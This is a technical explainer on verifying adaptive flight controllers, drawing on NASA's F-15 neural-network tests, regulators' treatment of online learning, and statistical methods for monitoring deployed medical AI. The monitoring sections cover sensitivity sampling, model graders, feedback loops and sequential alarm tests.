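DO-178B, aviation's software standard at the time, required software to behave in service as it had in testing. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues note that an adaptive controller is still deterministic, although it seems to break this rule by design, because the same inputs and starting conditions produce the same behaviour. In their view, the hard part is proving that the learning settles on an answer repeatably and quickly enough, and that it remains stable.

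Learning can settle on weights that are better than any similar set but far from the best. The result depends on the starting point, which designers can't set in advance because a pilot may switch the system on in mid-flight. Learning can also go wrong once the aircraft flies well, because the commands then hardly change and the system may start to learn from sensor noise. Engineers can add small deliberate movements to keep the data informative, but Jacklin and colleagues warn that such fixes are very hard to verify.

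Fast adaptation and stability also conflict. A higher learning rate usually helps the system adapt sooner but can make it overcorrect. On a damaged aircraft, the system may have only a few seconds to learn anything useful.

Jacklin and colleagues point out that engineers can sometimes avoid the problem with *gain scheduling*, in which they prepare several fixed sets of controller settings and the flight computer chooses between them according to speed, altitude and other conditions. Engineers can test each set before flight. Like a predetermined change control plan, this works best for conditions somebody foresaw, so it may not help with unexpected damage.

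### What a stability proof shows

Larson, Burken and colleagues report a Lyapunov stability proof for the F-15 system in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. The proof guarantees that the error and the networks' weights stay within bounds.

A Lyapunov proof treats the system a little like a ball rolling in a bowl. If friction keeps removing energy, the ball can't climb out. For an adaptive controller, the "energy" is a number V, which is never negative and which combines the aircraft's error with the distance between the current weights and ideal ones. In a simple case, the proof shows that:

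dV/dt ≤ −aV + b

The left side is the rate at which V changes. The positive number a represents how strongly the controller and its learning rule reduce V, and b accounts both for disturbances such as gusts and for errors the network can't correct. When V is greater than b/a, the right side is negative, so V must fall.

If a is 0.5 and b is 2, with time in seconds, the boundary is at V = 4. When V is 10, it must be falling by at least 3 per second. When V is below 4, it may rise but can't cross the boundary. Engineers can therefore limit the error without predicting which weights the network will learn.

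Larson and colleagues do not list their proof's assumptions. Such proofs usually assume that disturbances are limited in size, that some fixed set of weights would suit the damaged aircraft, and that the control surfaces can move as commanded. The last assumption fails when a surface reaches the end of its travel. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes note that this was more likely in large manoeuvres with the larger simulated failures.

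Jacklin and colleagues write that even when the assumptions hold, the theory doesn't let engineers calculate the size of the final bound or the time needed to reach it. In the simple equation, this is like knowing that a and b exist but not their values. The bound might be larger than the airframe can withstand.

A Lyapunov bound is still stronger in one respect than Feng's guarantee for approving updates, because it applies at every moment once the system is inside it. Feng's guarantee limits only the average loss over a long period.

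### Limiting what the networks could do

The networks ran on a single processor with no backup. Larson and colleagues were most worried about a "hardover", in which a faulty command moves a control surface rapidly to one side and keeps it there. They assumed that the networks might send such a command at any moment and designed monitors to protect the aircraft, rather than trying to predict everything the networks might learn.

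The first monitor checked quantities such as speed, roll rate and acceleration. If any of them left its permitted range, the flight computers disconnected the networks and returned to conventional control. This was not enough in tests. When the engineers tested a hardover that pitched the nose up, the monitor disconnected the networks at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the monitor never disconnected the networks because the sideways acceleration didn't reach its limit.

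The engineers then added a "floating limiter", which placed a moving window around each network's commands. Within the window, a command could change as fast as the control surfaces could move, but the window moved more slowly. If a command kept going in one direction, it reached the edge, where the limiter slowed it and stopped the network from learning. If this lasted more than a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the limiter disconnected the networks. With this limiter, the peak in the pitch test was about 2.3 g.

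To test the limiter, the engineers simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly and inserted a hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. They didn't fly a test if the simulated load on any monitored part of the airframe exceeded 80% of its design limit. They made an exception only if further analysis showed that the simulation's scripted stick movements had contributed to the excess and that the load stayed within 80% with a real pilot's recorded movements.

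The limiter was also too sensitive in a few simulations, disconnecting the networks almost as soon as they started. The engineers avoided this by running those simulations with a pilot's recorded stick movements, because a pilot could compensate for the aircraft's reduced stability.

The limiter also had to be strict before a failure but allow the larger commands that the networks needed after one. The engineers therefore gave it one set of limits for use before a failure, another for the three seconds after it, and a third for once the aircraft had settled.

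NASA also developed the Confidence Tool, which estimates the uncertainty of a network's outputs as it learns. Its results can indicate when to stop or restart learning, but Jacklin and colleagues note that the tool doesn't show whether the network has found the best solution or only a local optimum.

### What the flight tests found

In early 2006, two pilots flew the aircraft in formation while its computers held the left stabilator fixed. The stabilators are tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll, so with one held fixed, a pitch command produced only half the expected pitching force and also made the aircraft roll.

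Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report the pilots' ratings for precise tracking, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst):

| Position of the stuck stabilator | Pilot A, networks off | Pilot A, networks on | Pilot B, networks off | Pilot B, networks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (trim) position | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
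| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 for both |

The networks generally improved the pitch response but did not consistently improve the ratings. In two tests, Pilot B experienced a pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft swinging from side to side.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the final weights from each flight into a mathematical model and held them constant. They found that one of the pitch network's weights had grown enough to distort the aircraft's roll. A larger weight in the roll network would have corrected this, but that weight hardly changed because the roll errors were inside the dead zone, which was meant to stop the networks from overreacting.

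The ratings also show how hard it is to generalise from a test of an adaptive system. Without the networks, the aircraft responded in nearly the same way to all three failures once it had settled, but with the networks on, their weights ended up different for the two pilots, as did the handling, by a wide margin, in two of the tests. The pilots were learning too. Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 between flights with the networks off, so a simple before-and-after comparison might have mistaken the pilot's own progress for an effect of the networks.

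The networks were more useful in a second series of tests, in which the engineers made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, responded in flight. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the phase margin, which indicates how much extra delay a control system can tolerate before it becomes unstable. At the most severe setting flown with the networks on, the margin was 46 degrees, compared with 17 degrees when they were off.

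But when the pilot repeated a test that involved moving the stick faster and faster, the weights kept changing instead of settling, and one reached its cap. The stability proof had shown only that the weights would stay within bounds.

In slides about the programme, Bosworth reported that turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning, and that the monitors disconnected the networks only after the pilot made very aggressive movements. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, who worked on an improved system, concluded in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the earlier system had shown promise in handling destabilising damage but gave little or no improvement when a control surface failed.

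### Handing control to a simpler system

The F-15's monitors are an example of *run-time assurance*, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a learned one nears a limit. Zheng and colleagues' 2026 proposal for vehicles and drones has the same structure. With this design, engineers need less evidence about the learned controller but more about the monitor, the switch and the controller that takes over.

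The backup controller should have a different design from the main one. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that software usually fails because of design errors, which an identical backup would share. The backup also has to work in the conditions that cause the switch. This is hard to ensure when the network is meant to rescue a damaged aircraft, because conventional control may already be failing. In NASA's flights without the networks, the aircraft was only just stable at the most severe canard setting flown.

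Run-time assurance works best when a sensor can measure a quantity immediately, the quantity has a known safe limit, and there is enough time to act before the system crosses that limit. Acceleration is a good example, although the 10.5 g result shows that the monitor has to allow for momentum.

Diagnosis has none of these advantages. In the scan-reading example, no sensor can detect a missed case when it happens, and the label arrives 30 days later. The classifier also may not approach a limit gradually, since it can misread one scan and get the next one right. A radiologist could take over, but may not have time to read 2,000 extra scans a month.

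The hospital can still set limits on the quantities it can measure. For example, it could let an adaptive classifier move its threshold only within a range that the hospital has already tested. A program that drafts discharge letters could block any dose above a drug's maximum, but this wouldn't catch a permissible dose of the wrong drug. Statistical alarms can detect some of the remaining problems, but only after enough cases have accumulated.

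### How aviation regulators treat online learning

Work on certifying machine learning in aircraft has concentrated on models that finish learning before they enter service. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by experts from Airbus, Thales and other organisations, distinguishes this "offline" learning from "online" learning, which uses data collected during operation. The paper covers only offline learning, which it describes as a reasonable first step towards certification. The W-shaped process that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published with Daedalean is also limited to offline learning.

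EASA has since widened its work on AI, but has not announced a specific route to approval for models that learn in flight. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. In June 2026 it released *Proposed Issue 03* of its AI concept paper for comment (EASA, 2026). This draft guidance adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and advanced automation that may operate with no human user present.

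A system can use reinforcement learning without learning online. For example, a developer can train a controller by trial and reward in a simulator and freeze it before its first flight.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) calls for configuration control and for evidence that a system performs safely throughout its declared conditions of use, but sets no separate rule for online learning. Configuration control would be difficult for an adaptive controller, because its configuration changes during flight. In the United States, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) report raises concerns about whether DO-178B can feasibly apply to adaptive systems, and discusses certifying them at the level of the whole system.

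Methods for checking such a model in real time also remain scarce, as the 2026 paper on self-adaptive digital twins reported.

### Stable behaviour with the wrong target

A stability proof covers only the error that the designers chose to measure. On the F-15, that error was the difference between the aircraft's response and the reference model's. The networks did not measure the stability margin. Bosworth found that further learning brought the aircraft closer to the reference model but reduced its stability margin at high frequencies, which could eventually have caused the structure to vibrate. The networks would have reacted to the lost margin only after oscillations began. He suggested including the margin in the learning rule or allowing the reference model to adapt too.

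The same thing could happen in a hospital if the scan-reading classifier adjusted its own threshold to keep flagging 14% of scans, as it did at release. Suppose the number of true cases doubles from 100 to 200 a month, while the total remains at 2,000 scans. With the old threshold, the classifier would flag 180 true cases and 180 healthy people, or 18% of scans. It therefore raises the threshold until it flags only 280 people, which is 14% again. The system is stable and meets its target, but it now misses a larger share of cases just as the disease has become more common.

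## Measuring the quality of outputs in service

If a hospital's classifier always flags 14% of scans, the hospital can find out that the classifier is missing more cases only by measuring its sensitivity. This is easy before release, when the developers have a test set with known answers. Once the classifier is in service, the answers may arrive late, for only some cases, or never. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the lack of reliable correct answers among the barriers to checking that a deployed system still works, and cites a description of labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

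### What to measure for a classifier

With a correct label for every scan, the hospital can sort a month's results into four groups:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 190 | 280 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 1,710 | 1,720 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Sensitivity is 90 out of 100, and specificity is 1,710 out of 1,900. A patient with a flagged scan will care more about the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flags that are correct, which is 90 out of 280, or 32%. The *negative predictive value* (NPV), the share of unflagged scans that are free of disease, is 99.4%, but even a classifier that never flagged a scan would score 95%.

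One month's figures are imprecise. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs:

cases needed = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 384

Collecting that many true cases takes almost four months, plus 30 days for the last labels. Specificity again takes far less time to estimate, about six days for the same precision.

Labels that arrive at different speeds can also distort the PPV. If positive biopsies come back within a week but an all-clear takes a month, most of the first labels will be for true cases, and the PPV will look too high. The hospital should wait until it has the labels for a whole batch of scans before calculating the PPV.

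Many classifiers also give each scan a score, such as a 20% chance of disease. The scores are *calibrated* if they match the actual frequencies, so about 40 of every 200 scans with a score of 20% are true cases. To check this, the hospital groups scans by score and compares each group's average score with its share of true cases. Calibration can fail even when sensitivity and specificity hold steady. For example, if the number of true cases doubled to 200 a month, a flagged scan would have a 50% chance of showing disease instead of 32%, and the classifier's scores would be too low.

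Retraining can help or harm calibration. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, examined a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The frozen calculator lost calibration during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained one stayed calibrated. They also retrained a more complex type of model in a simulation where the patients did not change. Although they recalibrated its updates, they still got alarms in 19% of runs, compared with a target of 10%, because the recalibration had not kept every version accurate.

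An average can also hide poor performance on one group. Suppose 10 of the 100 monthly cases are patients with implants, and the classifier catches only 5 of them but 85 of the other 90. Overall sensitivity is still 90%. One month of data isn't enough to tell whether the group has a problem, because 5 out of 10 is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 20% to 80%. Collecting 384 cases from this group would take more than three years. Checking many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm, as testing many updates does. With 20 independent groups and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

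Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, discuss which performance criterion to monitor for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. A hospital could require the average positive and negative predictive values (PPV and NPV) to stay above set thresholds, or require the same within each of several named groups. The strictest option is to require that the predicted risk is never much more extreme than the true risk for any kind of patient. The averages are the easiest to interpret. The strictest requirement is the most sensitive to change, but overly extreme predictions for a tiny group are enough to breach it, and a breach may only mean that the model was poorly calibrated from the start.

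### Finding the cases the classifier missed

The invented hospital gets a label for every scan, but many real services investigate only people whose scans look suspicious. Suppose the hospital followed up only the 280 flagged scans. All 90 cases it confirmed would have been flagged, so the classifier's sensitivity would appear to be 100%. This is *verification bias*, which arises when a test's result affects who gets a definitive diagnosis.

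Tracking the share of flags that are correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV) doesn't solve the problem, because PPV can rise while the model misses more cases. The retrained model that failed the change control plan for missing 14 cases a month instead of 10 would have raised PPV from 32% to 48%.

To find the cases the system missed, reviewers have to read scans it did not flag. The 10 missed cases are among 1,720 unflagged scans, so reviewers must read about 172 to find one on average, and they still have a 35% chance of finding none.

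Reviewers don't have to read everything if the hospital chooses the scans at random and knows each scan's chance of selection. Suppose they check all 280 flagged scans and a random tenth of the unflagged ones. Each miss they find then stands for ten:

| Misses found in 172 scans | Probability | Estimated misses that month | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 39% | 10 | 90% |
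| 2 | 19% | 20 | 82% |
| 3 or more | 7% | 30 or more | 75% or less |

The estimated number of misses is right on average, but a single month's figure is of little use. After a year, the reviewers would have read 2,064 unflagged scans and found about 12 misses, but the sensitivity estimate would still have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way.

The hospital can do better by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 8 of the 10 misses are among the 172 unflagged scans with the highest scores. Reviewers could read half of those 172 scans and one in 18 of the remaining 1,548, which is again 172 scans in total. Each miss found in the high-scoring group would count as 2, and each miss found elsewhere as 18. The estimate would be about as precise as one from 330 unflagged scans chosen uniformly at random. But every scan must have some chance of review. If reviewers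 read only the high-scoring group, they would never see the cases where the classifier was confident but wrong.

Even a low rate of reviewer error can distort the sensitivity estimate. If reviewers wrongly see disease in 1% of healthy scans, they will report about 1.7 false misses among the 172 scans, in addition to the one real miss. Counting each reported miss as ten would put the classifier's sensitivity at about 77%. The hospital should confirm each suspected miss with another test before counting it.

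### Grading open-ended outputs

A discharge letter has no single correct wording, so the hospital can write a *rubric*, a list of questions that graders answer about each letter. They might check whether the letter gives the prescribed dose, names the right diagnosis, includes the follow-up date, and avoids claims that are not in the patient's record. The hospital should report each answer separately, because a letter with a tenfold overdose could otherwise score three out of four and pass.

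A rubric may also need to cover how the system reached its answer. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that systems that consult documents need separate measures for finding the documents and for using them. If a letter gives the wrong dose, the assistant may have found an outdated guideline, or found the right one and misread it. An agent that carries out tasks can take an unsafe step and still reach a correct result, so checking only the result would miss it.

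Before relying on a rubric, the hospital should check whether people apply it in the same way. Suppose two clinicians grade the same 200 letters. Both find a serious error in 10 letters, each finds one in 10 others that the other clinician passes, and both pass the remaining 170. They agree on 90% of the letters. But each clinician flags 10% of the letters, so they would agree on 82% by chance alone. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, allows for this:

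kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Of the 30 letters that at least one of the two clinicians flagged, both flagged only 10. They may need a clearer definition of a serious error, or some cases may be matters of judgement. Either way, the hospital shouldn't treat one clinician's grades as the truth.

If 5% of letters contain a serious error, the assistant may fail every time on 5% of patients, or one time in twenty on every patient. The first pattern suggests a specific fault, such as a missing guideline, while the second suggests random variation in the assistant's output. Each patient receives only one letter, so the hospital has to rerun saved inputs on the same version of the whole system to distinguish the two patterns.

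Detecting rare errors takes more runs than the three per question that Cacioli suggested for comparing versions. If the assistant gives a particular patient the wrong dose one time in ten, five runs have a 59% chance of missing the error, and the hospital would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of catching it. But to estimate the overall error rate, it is usually better to grade letters for more patients than to grade more runs for the same patients.

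Participants in NIST's workshops thought that monitoring teams pay too little attention to such uncertainty. Rao and colleagues report that one participant called measuring and recording it "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

### Letting a model do the grading

If the hospital sends 10,000 letters a month and its clinicians have time to grade 200, it may want to use a language model to grade the rest. Such graders have known biases. They tend to score longer answers higher, may favour the first of two answers, and may be lenient towards text from their own model family. They can also pass a fluent but false statement that a clinician would catch.

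The hospital can test for some of these faults by swapping the order of two answers, padding a letter with harmless text, or changing the dose in a hundred good letters to see how many errors the grader catches. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the hospital also needs real letters that clinicians have graded.

Even a fairly good grader can give a misleading total. Suppose 2% of letters contain a serious error, and the grader catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of good letters. It will flag 160 bad letters and 490 good ones, for an apparent error rate of 6.5%. If the hospital knows how often the grader makes each mistake, it can correct the figure:

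true error rate = (apparent rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%

The corrected figure is only as accurate as those two rates. If the grader actually flags 6% of good letters and the hospital assumes 5%, the corrected figure will be 3.3% instead of 2%. The rates may also change when a supplier updates the grader, so the hospital should rerun the grader on letters that clinicians have already graded. Otherwise the hospital might mistake a change in the grader for a change in the letters.

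A safer approach is to use the grader to decide which letters clinicians read, much as the classifier's scores guided the sampling of scans. Clinicians could grade 100 of the 650 letters that the grader flagged and 100 of the 9,350 that it passed, chosen at random within each group. If the results are weighted by the size of each group, the estimate will be right on average however bad the grader is. With the error rates above, the estimate would be about as precise as one from clinicians grading 430 letters chosen at random.

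Another option is to use several models as a jury. If three graders each independently misjudge 10% of letters, a majority vote will misjudge only 2.8%. If all three misjudge the same letters, the vote will misjudge 10%. Models trained on similar data probably fall in between.

The FDA is paying for research on this method. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the company will develop a jury of language models to evaluate AI-generated radiology reports across one million examinations. A sample that large will show precisely how often the models disagree, but only comparison with radiologists or later diagnoses can show how often they agree on a wrong answer. NIST's workshops did not settle how human and model graders should work together.

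### When a warning prevents what it predicted

Some systems change the outcomes that people use to judge them. The scan-reading classifier mostly avoids this problem because the disease is either present or absent at the time of the scan, but a system that predicts a future event does not. Feng and colleagues (2022) give the example of TREWS, a warning system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Its alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and more often, so a correct alert can look like a false alarm because the antibiotics prevented the shock.

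Suppose a system that predicts shock flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would go into shock under standard care. Doctors treat 80 of the 100, including 32 of those 40, and treatment prevents shock in 24. The hospital sees 16 cases of shock and calculates a positive predictive value (PPV) of 16%, although it would be 40% under standard care. If doctors prevented more cases, the measured PPV would fall further, and the hospital might switch off a system that was helping patients.

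The bias is usually in the opposite direction for patients the system did not flag. Doctors treat some of them on their own judgement and prevent some of the events the system failed to predict, so the NPV looks too high. Feedback can also make a warning appear correct. Feng and colleagues (2023) point out that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because a model rated that patient high-risk.

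The simplest remedy is to monitor only untreated patients, meaning those who received standard care, because no additional treatment changed their outcomes. Most of these patients are low-risk, so the model's overall error rate among them does not represent its error rate for all patients. Feng and colleagues therefore compare outcomes among untreated patients with the same predicted risk, and show that this can work under either of two conditions.

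The first condition is that, among patients with the same predicted risk and recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment is unrelated to the outcome they would have had without it. This fails if a doctor treats one of two such patients because that patient looks grey and nobody records their colour.

The second condition allows for such hidden reasons but requires their effect to stay constant. Suppose 30% of all patients with a given score would go into shock under standard care, but only 20% of the untreated patients do, because doctors treat the sickest. If the untreated figure rises to 28% and the 10-point gap remains, the risk for the whole group has risen to 38%. The hospital can measure this 8-point rise without knowing the size of the gap.

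That gap may not stay constant. A doctor who suspects that the model is getting worse may rely more on her own judgement, and so change which patients go untreated. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, this change coincided with the model's real decline and cut the chance of detecting it by 30%, though they considered such timing unlikely. If the model is also being retrained, the hospital must use separate patients for retraining and monitoring.

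When doctors trust a model too much, its decline also becomes harder to detect. In another of their simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the true risks changed most among the highest-risk patients, monitoring took much longer to detect the change because few of those patients went untreated. When the risks changed equally at both ends of the scale, trust made little difference.

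**Weighting patients by their chance of treatment.** The hospital can also weight each untreated patient by how unusual it was for a similar patient to go untreated. If one in five similar patients goes untreated, that patient counts as five. The review of unflagged scans uses the same arithmetic, but there the hospital set the probabilities itself. Here it has to estimate them from doctors' decisions, which change as doctors gain or lose trust in the model. A patient with a 1% chance of going untreated would count as 100, so a few people could dominate the result. If doctors treat everyone above a certain risk, there are no untreated patients above that risk to count. For these reasons, Feng and colleagues preferred to compare patients with the same predicted risk.

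A hospital could remove much of the guesswork by assigning treatment at random, or by withholding the model's recommendation from a random sample of patients, because it would then know the probability of each assignment. Withholding antibiotics from a patient who clearly needs them would be unethical, but a hospital might randomise follow-up appointments for patients whose risk of readmission is near the threshold. The results would apply only to patients near that threshold.

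Researchers have also proposed ways to tell whether the model or something outside it caused a change in the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such feedback, lists CB-PDD, which tries to make this distinction, and causal monitoring of particular groups of patients, which works only if the data can reveal the model's effect.

A hospital could measure whether patients do better with the system than without it, instead of measuring the accuracy of its predictions. For example, TREWS, a sepsis warning system, reduced deaths in hospital. The effect on patients is probably more important than accuracy, but measuring it would not show whether the predictions were slowly getting worse while doctors made up for it.

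### Estimating accuracy without labels

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports that labels are often missing while a system is running, so monitoring teams track changes in the model's inputs and predictions as substitutes for its accuracy. These substitutes can overstate or understate a change in accuracy. In the London breast screening study, Google's system suddenly recalled far too many women, although it separated cancers from normal scans as well as before.

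A more direct method uses the model's own scores. If the scores are calibrated, their total estimates the number of true cases. Suppose the scores of all 2,000 scans add up to 100 and those of the 280 flagged scans add up to 90. The estimated sensitivity is then 90%, and the hospital can calculate it the same day. But calibration is one of the properties most likely to fail after a change. If the classifier becomes overconfident, the method will overestimate its accuracy.

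The hospital could instead run a second model and count disagreements. This can reveal errors that only one of the models makes, but not errors they share.

No method that uses only inputs and outputs can detect every loss of accuracy. Two hospitals could have identical scans and identical flags even though one has adopted a new definition of the disease. The classifier's sensitivity would differ between them, but any estimate based on scans and flags alone would be the same for both. Label-free estimates are therefore useful for deciding when to collect labels and which cases to review first. They can replace labels only if there is good reason to believe that the relation between scans and disease has stayed the same.

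### What organisations monitor in practice

Many organisations monitor their deployed systems in some way, but there is little good evidence about how well their methods work. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested the method offline or in controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. The evidence was especially weak for generative AI, where it came mostly from non-academic sources and vendors' claims.

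NIST held three workshops in 2025 with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sorted the results into six kinds of monitoring: whether a system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what wider effects it has. For the first kind, participants mostly knew what they wanted to measure but not how. They lacked good labelled data, a baseline for comparison, and agreed thresholds for action. Pop-up surveys were a poor substitute, since people tend to answer them only when unhappy. The report collects opinions and does not measure how common each practice is.

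In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA wrote that developers and others evaluate many AI medical devices mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked which measures people use in clinical practice, how they balance expert review with automated monitoring, and what prompts them to investigate further. It was particularly interested in methods already in use at scale.

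Device companies asked FDA to rely on existing rules, including those for handling complaints, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Complaints work best for errors that somebody notices. A patient whose disease the classifier missed has no reason to complain until symptoms appear, and may never connect them with the scan. The American Hospital Association (AHA) told FDA that the agency's system for reporting harm has categories for malfunction, injury and death, but none for problems specific to AI. AHA suggested adding fields for unstable algorithms and for differences between the training data and the patients.

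FDA has since started to pay for independent monitoring. ECRI (2026), a non-profit that works on healthcare safety, announced in December that the agency had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Its chief executive had said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help build a method for measuring performance over time (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that hospitals can join an advisory group until March 2027, and that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data and publish its results on public dashboards. FDA is also researching federated evaluation, in which hospitals test a model on their own data and share only the results.

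Combining results from many hospitals would help most with small groups of patients. About 40 hospitals like the hypothetical one would together see 384 cases among patients with implants in a month, while one hospital would need three years. But if they all followed up only flagged scans, the combined estimate of sensitivity would be more precise but no more accurate. To correct this, each hospital would also have to check a random sample of its unflagged scans, and few are likely to do so unless somebody pays for the reviewers' time.

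## Detecting change and choosing a response

Even a classifier that never changes will, by chance, miss more cases in some weeks than in others. A hospital that monitors the classifier's sensitivity therefore needs a rule for deciding when a run of missed cases is more than chance, and a plan for how to respond.

### Why a weekly significance test fails

Suppose the hospital checks every week whether the scan-reading classifier misses more than 10% of true cases, using an ordinary significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate. As with repeated tests of updates, the risk of at least one false alarm grows over repeated tests. If each test uses only the latest week's cases and the true miss rate is exactly 10%, that risk over a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

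The hospital could instead test all the cases collected so far at each check. Successive tests then share most of their data, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows more slowly, reaching about 32% after 50 checks. But it keeps rising towards 100%, because the number of misses varies by chance around its expected value and will eventually be far enough from it to look significant at one of the checks.

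Dividing the 5% among the year's 52 tests would leave about 0.1% for each. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) notes that such naive corrections are too conservative because they ignore the dependence between the tests. The hospital would also have none of the 5% left for the second year.

The error rate of a *sequential test* covers all the checks the hospital will ever make, so the hospital can check the result after each new label and act at any time.

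### A test that works like a bet

Many sequential tests work like a bet against the classifier. To test whether the classifier misses at most 10% of true cases, the hospital keeps a score:

1. Start the score at 1.
2. When a label reveals a missed case, double the score.
3. When a label confirms a case the classifier caught, multiply the score by 8/9.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

The multipliers compare a miss rate of 20% with one of 10%. A miss is twice as likely at the higher rate, and a catch is 80/90, or 8/9, as likely. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, give a general form of this test:

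new score = old score × (1 + stake × (miss − allowance))

Here "miss" is 1 for a missed case and 0 for a caught one, and the *allowance* is the highest acceptable miss rate. An allowance of 0.1 and a stake of 10/9 give the multipliers above.

If the classifier misses 10% of cases, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the score stays the same on average. If it misses fewer, the score shrinks on average.

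Suppose 1,000 hospitals run this test on classifiers with a 10% miss rate, and each stops when its score reaches 20. Choosing when to stop can't make a fair bet profitable, so the scores still add up to no more than 1,000 on average. Fifty scores of 20 already add up to 1,000, so on average at most 50 of the hospitals, or 5%, can ever have a false alarm. This result, Ville's inequality, doesn't require the cases to be independent, but each case's chance of being a miss, given everything that came before, must be at most 10%. The hospital must also fix the multipliers before it sees the label.

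We can estimate how quickly the test detects a real problem by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If the miss rate is 20% from the start, each true case adds an average of 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(8/9) = 0.0444 to the logarithm of the score. The alarm goes off when this logarithm reaches ln 20 = 3.00, which takes about 67 true cases. The hospital sees that many in 20 days and then waits 30 days for the last labels. Over those 50 days, the classifier misses about 17 more cases than it should. The number of cases needed varies greatly by chance, with a standard deviation of about 60.

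The stake of 10/9 is best for a miss rate of 20%, but it works poorly for lower miss rates. At 15%, the score takes about 780 cases to reach 20, and at 14% it tends to fall. A smaller bet, which multiplies the score by 1.5 for a miss and by 17/18 for a catch, takes about 245 cases at 15% and 85 at 20%. It is probably better for a hospital that doesn't know how bad a failure will be.

Dubey and Huo avoid having to choose a stake by letting the monitor set each one from past results. In simulations with an allowance of 10%, this version raised an alarm within 5,000 true cases in 60% of runs when the miss rate rose to 12.3%, and in about 99% when it rose to 14.6% or more. The hospital would need more than four years to collect that many true cases, so it cannot detect a small decline quickly with any stake.

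Late labels are harmless if the delay doesn't depend on the result. But if caught cases are labeled within a week and missed cases are discovered months later, the caught cases lower the score first and delay the alarm.

### A failure after a good year

The test can be very slow to detect a rise in the miss rate after a long stable period. Suppose the classifier misses exactly 10% of cases for a year. After 120 misses and 1,080 catches, the score is 2¹²⁰ × (8/9)¹⁰⁸⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁹. If the miss rate then doubles, the score has to recover from that low value before the test can detect the change. That takes about 1,060 true cases, or more than ten months, plus 30 days for the labels to arrive. By then, the classifier has missed more than 110 extra cases.

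The usual remedy is to restart the score. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes two ways to do this. In the CUSUM method, the hospital resets the score to 1 before each update if it has fallen below 1, so good service can't keep lowering it over many cases. In the Shiryaev–Roberts method, the hospital adds 1 to the score before each multiplication, which is like sending in a new gambler with every case and adding up all their winnings.

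Restarting changes the guarantee. If the hospital raises an alarm at a score of 20, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 true cases, which the hospital sees in six days. That guarantee is almost useless. To guarantee an average of at least a year between false alarms, the hospital has to raise the threshold to 1,200.

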